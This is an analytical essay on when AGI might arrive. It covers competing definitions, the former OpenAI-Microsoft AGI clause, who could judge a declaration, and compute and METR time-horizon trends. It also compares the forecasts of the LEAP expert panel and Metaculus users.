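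Astra invents answers less often than its predecessor, Sol, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. Live Science reports that the rate of invented answers fell from 92% to 51% in Artificial Analysis's testing and from 12.2% to 4.2% in OpenAI's. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noticed that OpenAI changed Astra's published figure to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back. People invent things too, so a definition that requires reliability should state the acceptable error rate and the tasks it applies to.

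#### Efficiency of learning

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a human brain and would learn and reason much better than people do, despite having read far less. Bach's standard is similar to François Chollet's efficiency-based definition but higher, since his system would outdo people.

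Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly counter Bach's objection, because on most levels it worked out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than the human baseline. But that test measures learning inside a game, and Bach also objects to the amount of training beforehand, which for Astra took more than 100,000 graphics processors. An employer has no reason to care how much data a model was trained on. The objection matters more in fields with little data, because a system that needs a million examples can't learn from the fifty that exist.

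#### Originality

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, has been using Astra. He finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and he thinks it lacks a creative spark. This is a very demanding test of human-level ability, because Goertzel is an experienced AI researcher, and a system that could do whatever he can would outperform most people at most desk jobs.

There is also some evidence against his view. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI says Astra helped to lower it to 186. That is new mathematics, which Goertzel presumably couldn't have produced on his own in an afternoon. He may want a new idea, as the Einstein test requires, rather than a better number, but hardly any human could pass that test either.

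If AGI means taking over most paid work, as in the charter, the objections about continual learning and reliability are the strongest. Nearly all workers learn on the job, and employers trust most of them with routine tasks. The objections about original ideas and the amount of training material are weaker, because most workers never have an idea like relativity and employers don't judge them by how many books they had to read to become competent.

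### What a declaration was worth

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave AGI a legal meaning. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter. Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. If the board had declared AGI, OpenAI could have kept the new system for itself, and Microsoft would have lost access to the most valuable result of the research it was funding.

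The clause was supposed to prevent a commercial investor from controlling AGI, which is why a non-profit board would decide whether AGI had been reached. It also gave OpenAI bargaining power, because even if Microsoft thought a declaration was unlikely, it couldn't plan its products around technology that another company's board might take away.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial threshold for AGI. OpenAI would reach it only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and couldn't plausibly claim to be close.

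Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Suppose five companies built systems that could do every desk job, and competition pushed prices down to the cost of electricity. None of them would make $100 billion in profit, so by this measure none would have AGI. But a company with a very popular AI video app might reach the threshold with a system that could do nothing else.

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain what standard they would apply. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. Under the earlier agreement, Microsoft would have lost its privileged access once AGI was official (Exame, 2026).

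After October 2025, a verified declaration would also have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, along with Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if that access hadn't already expired in 2030. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it, each year earlier that the panel verified AGI would have saved OpenAI $10 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount.

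On 27 April 2026 the companies dropped the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* sets out the new terms. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, regardless of how capable the models become. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20% of what it earns by selling OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. The talks apparently came about because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract, not because of AGI.

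Exame adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI. Neither company now gains anything under the contract from a declaration. Microsoft once had strong reason to dispute such a claim, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring and would benefit if talk of AGI made investors value OpenAI more highly.

If Brockman had made his statement a year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have read it closely. By September 2026, only researchers, journalists and competitors had a reason to challenge it, and none of them could force OpenAI to disclose anything.

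### Five possible judges

| Judge | Expertise | Independence | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Very high | Low, since it can profit from the claim | Complete, including unreleased models |
| Expert panel under a contract | Potentially high | Depends on who appoints it | Depends on the contract |
| Benchmark organisation | High on what it tests | Fairly high, but it needs developers' cooperation | Usually limited to running the model |
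| Forecasting platform | High on writing precise questions | High | Public information only |
| Court | Low, but it can hear from experts | High | Can order the parties to disclose evidence |

The developer knows the most about the system and has the strongest reason to exaggerate. It might also have a reason to keep quiet, if declaring AGI would bring regulation or lose it a contract.

ARC Prize shows both the value and the limits of a benchmark organisation. Its president, Greg Kamradt, supplied a quotation for OpenAI's launch post, which calls Astra the best model ARC Prize has ever tested. But he also wrote that ARC Prize was not claiming that Astra is AGI. He was in a good position to judge how well Astra learns new games, and he didn't extend that result to other abilities. Walsh suspects that there will never be a single test for AGI because it is general. If he's right, no organisation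 that runs one benchmark can establish on its own that AGI has arrived.

A forecasting platform such as Metaculus writes down in advance exactly what will count as AGI, and it has little stake in whether the answer is yes or no. But it can't examine an unreleased model, so its ruling could come months after the event and depend on what the developer chose to publish.

Of the bodies that might declare AGI, a court has come closest to being asked directly whether it has arrived. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI in California, seeking a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the case a few months later, before the court ruled. The court could have made OpenAI produce internal documents and its researchers testify under oath, which no benchmark organisation can do. But courts settle disputes about rights, and this one could hear the question only because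 a contract mentioned AGI. The new contract between Microsoft and OpenAI leaves them no similar dispute to take to court.

Of the five, an expert panel could be the best judge if it had a published definition, members acceptable to both sides and full access to the model. The definition matters most, because the same experts could examine Astra thoroughly and conclude that it is AGI by Agüera y Arcas's standard but not by Walsh's.

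No government has taken on the task of declaring that AGI has arrived. American agencies examined Astra before its release under a voluntary arrangement that gives them up to 30 days with a model but no power to block it, as The Next Web explains. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, including its source code, if the documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific advisers raise an alarm. These powers concern safety, and a regulator can use them against a model that is good at breaking into computers without deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

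## Why do so many forecasts name a year near 2030?

Most forecasts of AGI around 2030 rest on two arguments. The compute argument is that companies can keep multiplying the computing power, money and electricity they put into AI until about 2030, when they will probably run into limits, so the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is higher before then than after. The trend argument extrapolates from the length of software task that the best models can complete, which has been doubling every few months. A few more years of doubling would bring it to projects that take a person a year.

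### Twelve times more effective compute a year

Leading developers have used over four times as much computing power to train their models each year, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on the risks of AI. Higher spending accounts for a factor of about 2.5, more powerful chips for 1.3, and chips better suited to AI for another 1.3. Researchers also find methods that get the same result with less computing power, which contributes a further factor of about three. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly twelvefold growth a year in "effective compute".

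At that rate, a developer in 2028 could train a model with about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. GPT-4 had a similar advantage over GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. People who expect AGI soon think another jump of that size could be enough. Test scores have tended to rise steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, which supports their view, but nobody knows how much compute AGI needs.

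Developers have also changed how they use training compute. GPT-4's went mostly to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, companies have gained more from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its developers adjust it towards whatever worked. This eased a looming shortage of training text, because the model's correct solutions can help train its successor. Reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training compute in 2024, so for a while it could grow much faster than the total. It now uses more than half, so it can no longer outgrow the total by much.

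### What runs out around 2030

Money is the least urgent limit. Amodei has projected that a training run at 2028 scale would cost about $10 billion, which several companies can afford. Another hundredfold increase in scale would cost trillions of dollars, much of which would have to come from AI revenue.

Chip production may soon limit the growth of computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and it has increased production quickly by switching capacity from phones to AI. AI chips already take up about half of its most advanced capacity, so it can double that share only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, total computing power would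 grow by 56% a year instead of tripling. A ninefold increase, which now takes two years, would take about five.

Electricity could run short at about the same time. AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need at least 40%. A shortage of research staff would develop more slowly. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep growing at that rate for long.

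The usual reply is that more spending could ease these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment in five years, and an AI industry with trillions in revenue could pay for far more. This is a good reason to doubt that growth will stop suddenly in 2030, but a weaker reason to expect it to continue at the present rate, because power stations and chip factories take years to build however much companies spend.

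The limits may not matter much for at least the next year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR researchers who examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, though they had little confidence in that conclusion. They also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If AI sped up its own improvement even more, that could make up for slower growth in chips. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains.

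### Why the chance per year falls

Slower growth in effective compute after 2030 would make each later year less likely to be the one in which AGI arrives. Suppose the amount of effective compute AGI needs is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, developers cover slightly more than one order of magnitude annually. AGI then has about an 11% chance of arriving in any given year, or 43% over the four years to the end of 2030. If growth then drops to 2.3 times a year, the chance for each later year is about 4%.

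The 43% depends entirely on the range of ten factors of ten, which was invented for this example. If the unknown amount could lie anywhere in the next forty factors of ten, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would be only 11%, although each year before then would still be about three times as likely as each year after. The compute argument can therefore explain why someone who thinks AGI is fairly close would name a year before 2030, but it gives someone who thinks AGI is very far away little reason to change their mind.

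Assuming no major pause, 80,000 Hours gives very rough odds of 40% for AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a slower arrival before 2036, and 30% for everything else. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Sarma and colleagues say other models based on compute also tend to give dates in the 2030s. They consider compute trends one of the better-founded inputs to a forecast, because the trends follow from the economics of hardware, but want independent researchers to test the models much more rigorously than anyone has so far.

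### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend argument relies mostly on METR's time horizons. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate.
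2. An AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, with a limit on time and on how much text it can produce.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve uses the logarithm of the time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.
4. METR finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

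The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half), and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's horizon is 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. Then *k* is about 0.84, and the curve predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks.

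The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

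### The latest values

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. Most are rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Opus 4.5 figure is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
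| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

METR has revised its tasks and methods, so small differences between rows mean little. When METR (2026) re-estimated the values for 14 models in January on a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

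Those margins have become very wide. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model accurately, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

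On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for Astra comes from this update indirectly, through *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from The Information. Faisal also reports a doubling time of 3.6 months.

That doubling time is the shortest of three competing estimates. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. 80,000 Hours gives four months for the period since then. Someone who uses four months instead of seven expects the recent acceleration to last.

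A few noisy results can change the estimated doubling time a lot. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon in the table doubled about every 3.4 months. If the true value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of METR's range, the doubling time would be 4.8 months, and at the top it would be 2.1 months. METR fits its trend to many models, so it is steadier than a comparison of two, but the newest models strongly influence any claim that progress has recently sped up.

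### An extrapolation from March 2026

Extending the trend takes one formula:

doublings needed = log₂(target length / current horizon)

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours in March 2026, and its 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. (80,000 Hours rounds the best 80% figure to three hours, and another writer gives four, which would bring the dates forward by less than three months.)

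| Target | Success rate | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 50% | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Work-year | 50% | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Work-month | 80% | 5.8 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| Work-year | 80% | 9.3 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

The work-year dates all fall between 2028 and 2031, which largely explains why so many forecasts name a year near 2030. The results for Astra are early but weak support for the four-month trend. A 40-hour horizon is 1.3 doublings above 16 hours, so it should have arrived around the end of August 2026 on the four-month trend and at the end of the year on the seven-month trend. Astra came out on 3 September. The support is weak because 16 hours was only a minimum and METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks.

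The table illustrates the trend argument and isn't a forecast. It starts from a number at the edge of what METR could measure, and it assumes the same doubling rate will hold for tasks up to a hundred times longer. Like most forecasts, it also assumes that no war, recession or government ban interrupts the trend. A model that can do year-long software projects isn't AGI under most definitions. Reaching the shorter target would still matter, though. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider once AI can complete software projects that take several weeks by itself.

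A slowdown in the growth of computing power could delay the slower forecasts by years but the faster ones by only months. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both computing power and research staff slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. If each doubling of the 80% horizon took two and a half times as long from January 2029, the horizon on the four-month trend would reach a work-year in September 2029 instead of April, because it would already be close when the slowdown began. On the seven-month trend, it would reach a work-year in the middle of 2035 instead of August 2031.

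Extrapolating AI revenue gives a similar date to extrapolating time horizons. The leading AI companies' combined revenue is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled each year since 2022. If it kept tripling, it would reach $10 trillion around the end of 2030, which 80,000 Hours thinks would require something close to AGI. This mostly restates the question of when AGI will arrive, because revenue can only grow that much if AI becomes able to do the work. The revenue growth is still useful evidence that companies can pay for the next round of training.

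### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's older tasks are as self-contained as GDPval's, and software can score the results. Lee points out that in a real workplace, colleagues may not agree on whether the work is good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these problems mean we can learn almost nothing from the measurements about whether AI will replace workers. He adds that the human timings come from a small and biased sample, but this matters less than he suggests. If every human time were twice too long, the true horizons would be half as long as measured, a difference of one doubling, or four to seven months of progress. It would be a bigger problem if the timings were more inflated for long tasks than for short ones, because that would also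 exaggerate the rate of growth.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer, with weaker data. METR reports similar exponential trends but very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter is about ten doublings behind. That is a little over three years if horizons double every four months, and nearly six if they double every seven. If a definition of AGI covers most kinds of work, its arrival date depends on these lagging fields.

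In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects that the trend is slower in real work too. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for impossible instructions and broken tools, yet an estimate based on benchmarks would be 33 times longer. At four months per doubling, that gap equals 20 months of progress. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

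OpenAI's November figures look better for longer tasks. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at a success rate of about 23% more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Agents may be getting better at hard tasks without becoming reliable at easy ones, in which case both Naam and the people he criticises are partly right. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

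METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

According to 80,000 Hours, the strongest case against AGI by 2030 is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, and much professional work has no such answer. AI might therefore become superhuman at mathematics and programming but stay a tool everywhere else. One reply is that training on checkable problems seems to improve other skills a bit. OpenAI's o1 got better at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. Another is that AI can grade attempts at work that has no single right answer, since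 judging a business strategy is easier than inventing one. But a model with poor judgment will train its successor badly, so the poor results on philosophical arguments are a reason to be careful with this second reply.

AI's progress on problems with checkable answers has surprised even people who expected rapid progress. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article's author predicted that AI would score 32% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated the set by September 2026. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that AI will keep exceeding expectations in mathematics and still be unsure whether it will do so in management.

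### Half right isn't reliable

Marcus's main complaint about METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a 50% success rate isn't reliable performance. For example, Opus 4.5's time horizon was almost five hours at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%.

METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If that's right, requiring a higher success rate delays the date without changing the trend. In the table above, moving from 50% to 80% delays the date of a work-year horizon by nine months on the faster trend and sixteen months on the slower one.

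But many jobs require a success rate much higher than 80%. The fitted curve with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours implies a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. These estimates are rough because they come from the end of the curve, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one. If the estimates are right, going from four minutes to a work-year at 99% would take almost 15 doublings. That would happen by early 2031 if the horizon doubles every four months, or by late 2034 if it doubles every seven.

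People don't complete 99% of their year-long projects either, so a 99% standard is probably too strict for long work. But they do notice most of their mistakes along the way, and small improvements in an agent's ability to do this can greatly increase how often it succeeds. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. An agent could therefore go from useless to useful quite suddenly, which is roughly what programmers reported in early 2026.

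### Does it get too expensive?

Longer time horizons matter less if a model needs far more computing power per run to achieve them. METR has begun to measure this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the metric's first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1% increase in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so hiring a person was cheaper for all but fairly small budgets.

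This result comes from one contest, the human cost is very uncertain, and the models started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times. Costs also fall quickly, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance has dropped about tenfold every two years, which usually makes models cheaper to run as well. An agent that costs twice as much as a person today could be much cheaper by 2028. High costs are therefore a better reason to doubt mass use in the first year or two than to doubt that AI will reach the ability at all, since a company might pay $1 million to solve one valuable problem.

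### The wrong path, or a missing piece?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because no text explains this. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, and GPT-4 could do so easily.

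People who expect AGI soon often repeat this story, and it is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what language models can never do. But answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot that clears a table, so LeCun may have chosen a bad example for a sound argument. Despite his doubts about language models, he said in 2025 that human-level AI was "several years" away and might not take decades, presumably by another method.

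80,000 Hours replies that whenever one source of progress has slowed, researchers have found another, usually within a year or two. But if LeCun is right, AGI needs an advance as fundamental as deep learning, and the article estimates that such advances occur about once a decade. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next four years is about a third, and it would also have to be the advance that AGI needs.

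Others think the basic approach may work but lacks memory and the ability to learn on the job. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He had clearly underestimated coding agents. But an agent can transform programming and still forget overnight everything it learned about a company, so his change of mind doesn't settle whether memory is a serious obstacle.

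The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI won't be able to learn most jobs without continual learning and much greater efficiency. 80,000 Hours accepts that these advances might take a bigger breakthrough, but thinks that more pretraining and the ability to handle more text at once might be enough. Hassabis counts memory and continual learning among the unsolved problems, but based on his latest forecast, he seems to expect someone to solve them soon.

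METR's time horizons provide little evidence about who is right. Its tasks are designed for people with no previous knowledge of the project, such as new hires or freelancers, so a model loses very little by having no memory of the previous month's work, which someone a year into a job relies on constantly.

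## What do forecasting panels and platforms expect?

Extrapolating a trend leaves out most of what could interrupt it. Forecasting panels and platforms try to take everything into account by combining people's probability estimates, but their dates differ widely. The AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give a median year of 2050 for AGI. Users of Metaculus give November 2030 for the "first general AI system". The AI Futures Project, a small group that combines a mathematical model with its own judgement, expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

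### A panel that votes on AGI

*Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. They give probabilities and written reasons, which totalled 1.7 million words by the time of the panel's founding paper.

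The panel answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The panel's definition of AGI is one of the most demanding in use. The system has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one is enough to fail. Suppose that in 2035 AI is better than top accountants, programmers and translators but still worse than top diplomats. That might qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform humans only at "most economically valuable work", but not under the panel's definition. The system must also be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

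More than half the panellists must then agree that AGI exists, so the forecasters are predicting each other's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most colleagues will deny it until 2045 should answer 2045. Questions like this are easy to mishandle, and the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error involving one. The vote would also be hard to organise, because the survey is supposed to last three years and somebody would have to reassemble a panel decades later.

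### From 2050 to a 40% chance

Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 lowers each of the experts' figures.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall median is therefore about 2057 rather than 2050. The superforecasters' figures similarly imply a 40% chance by 2047.

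These results are approximate because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Take three invented experts:

- Ana gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, an 80% chance by 2050. Her overall chance by 2050 is 76%.
- Ben's answers are 80% and 30%, which makes 24%.
- Carla's are 40% and 50%, which makes 20%.

The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 24%. If Ana and Carla kept their first answers but the second answers were 50% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 30% for Carla, the two medians would not change and the median overall chance would be about 48%. Readers therefore need the individual answers to tell whether multiplying the panel's medians overstates or understates the median overall chance.

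The median of 2050 is also the middle of a wide range of opinions, and many of the experts would reject it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts.

### Big effects before AGI?

The same panel expects AI to change society much sooner than its AGI date suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts how important AI will be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

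Levels 9 and 10 together get 35%, while the chance of AGI by 2039 was only 20%. A change as big as agriculture is roughly what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians, but they fit the idea that AI could transform society without beating top professionals in every office occupation. They are also a reason not to treat 2050 as the date when the panel expects AI to start mattering.

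The experts also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a work-year requires eight more doublings in length, which would take three to five years at the rates METR and others have measured. An expert who says 2030 for eight-hour tasks and 2050 for AGI must therefore think either that the trend will slow down or that a system able to do year-long software projects will still be far short of AGI. Both views are reasonable, but they need different evidence to support them.

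### Eight tests on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines the predictions and scores people on their accuracy. About 1,800 users have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and about 1,900 have done so for the "first general AI system". Each question sets four criteria, and a single system must meet all of them. The statuses below are an interpretation of public evidence, not rulings by Metaculus.

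| Question | What the system must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust test of common-sense sentences | Probably met |
| Weakly general | Match a 75th-percentile student in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Score met, but with an outdated limit on training data |
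| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| First general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who ask hard questions | No accepted demonstration |
| First general | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | Needs a robot, no accepted demonstration |
| First general | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | Average met on an outdated test |
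| First general | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably met on an outdated test |

The business professor Ethan Mollick claimed in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four weakly general criteria, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the sentence test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. A single newer model can presumably pass all three.

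The Turing test is the weakest of his three tests. Judges in past Loebner contests asked chatbots the kind of common-sense question that appears in the second test. A strict judge could refuse to count GPT-4.5's pass on Jones and Bergen's version, because the games lasted five minutes and the interrogators mostly made small talk.

The SAT criterion is outdated for a different reason. An early version of the Metaculus question allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. That limit made sense when researchers trained a system for one purpose, but today's models learn from a large part of the internet, which contains many practice exams. A model could get every answer right and still break the rule, and outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

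Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 quickly, so it may well be able to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game. But this criterion may stay unresolved, because the question requires a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers, and no company earns much by providing one.

The second question is harder mainly because of the model car. Its Turing test is also stricter. According to a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the judges have two hours and instructions to ask difficult questions.

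Some users probably read "general AI" in the title and give a date for their own idea of AGI rather than for these exact tests.

### Metaculus dates went out and came back

| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
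| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that by July 2023, a few months after GPT-4's release, Metaculus' median date for weakly general AI was about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. January 2026 passed without a qualifying system. An archived copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), apparently from 2025, already gave a median of October 2026, and the median had slipped to 2028 in Metaculus' list of 20 June 2026.

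The other question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed a similar path. Its median forecast was April 2030 in early 2025 and had moved nearly three years later by June 2026. It then came forward by more than two years between June and October 2026, perhaps because of Astra. The October median was November 2030, seven months later than the one from early 2025. These forecasts moved steadily earlier from 2020 to 2023, but they have not done so since.

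The newest medians come from Metaculus' list of 26 October 2026, which also shows the middle half of the forecasts. For weakly general AI, that middle half runs from 23 September 2026 to November 2029. The early end had already passed, so the forecasters gave about a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed. A past date was still possible because the rules use the date when someone first described the system in public, even if judges accept it much later. Some users may also have left old predictions in place.

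Metaculus users' forecast for the first general system has a middle half that runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus users therefore put about a 25% chance on a date after October 2036, which is three years before the LEAP panel's early quartile.

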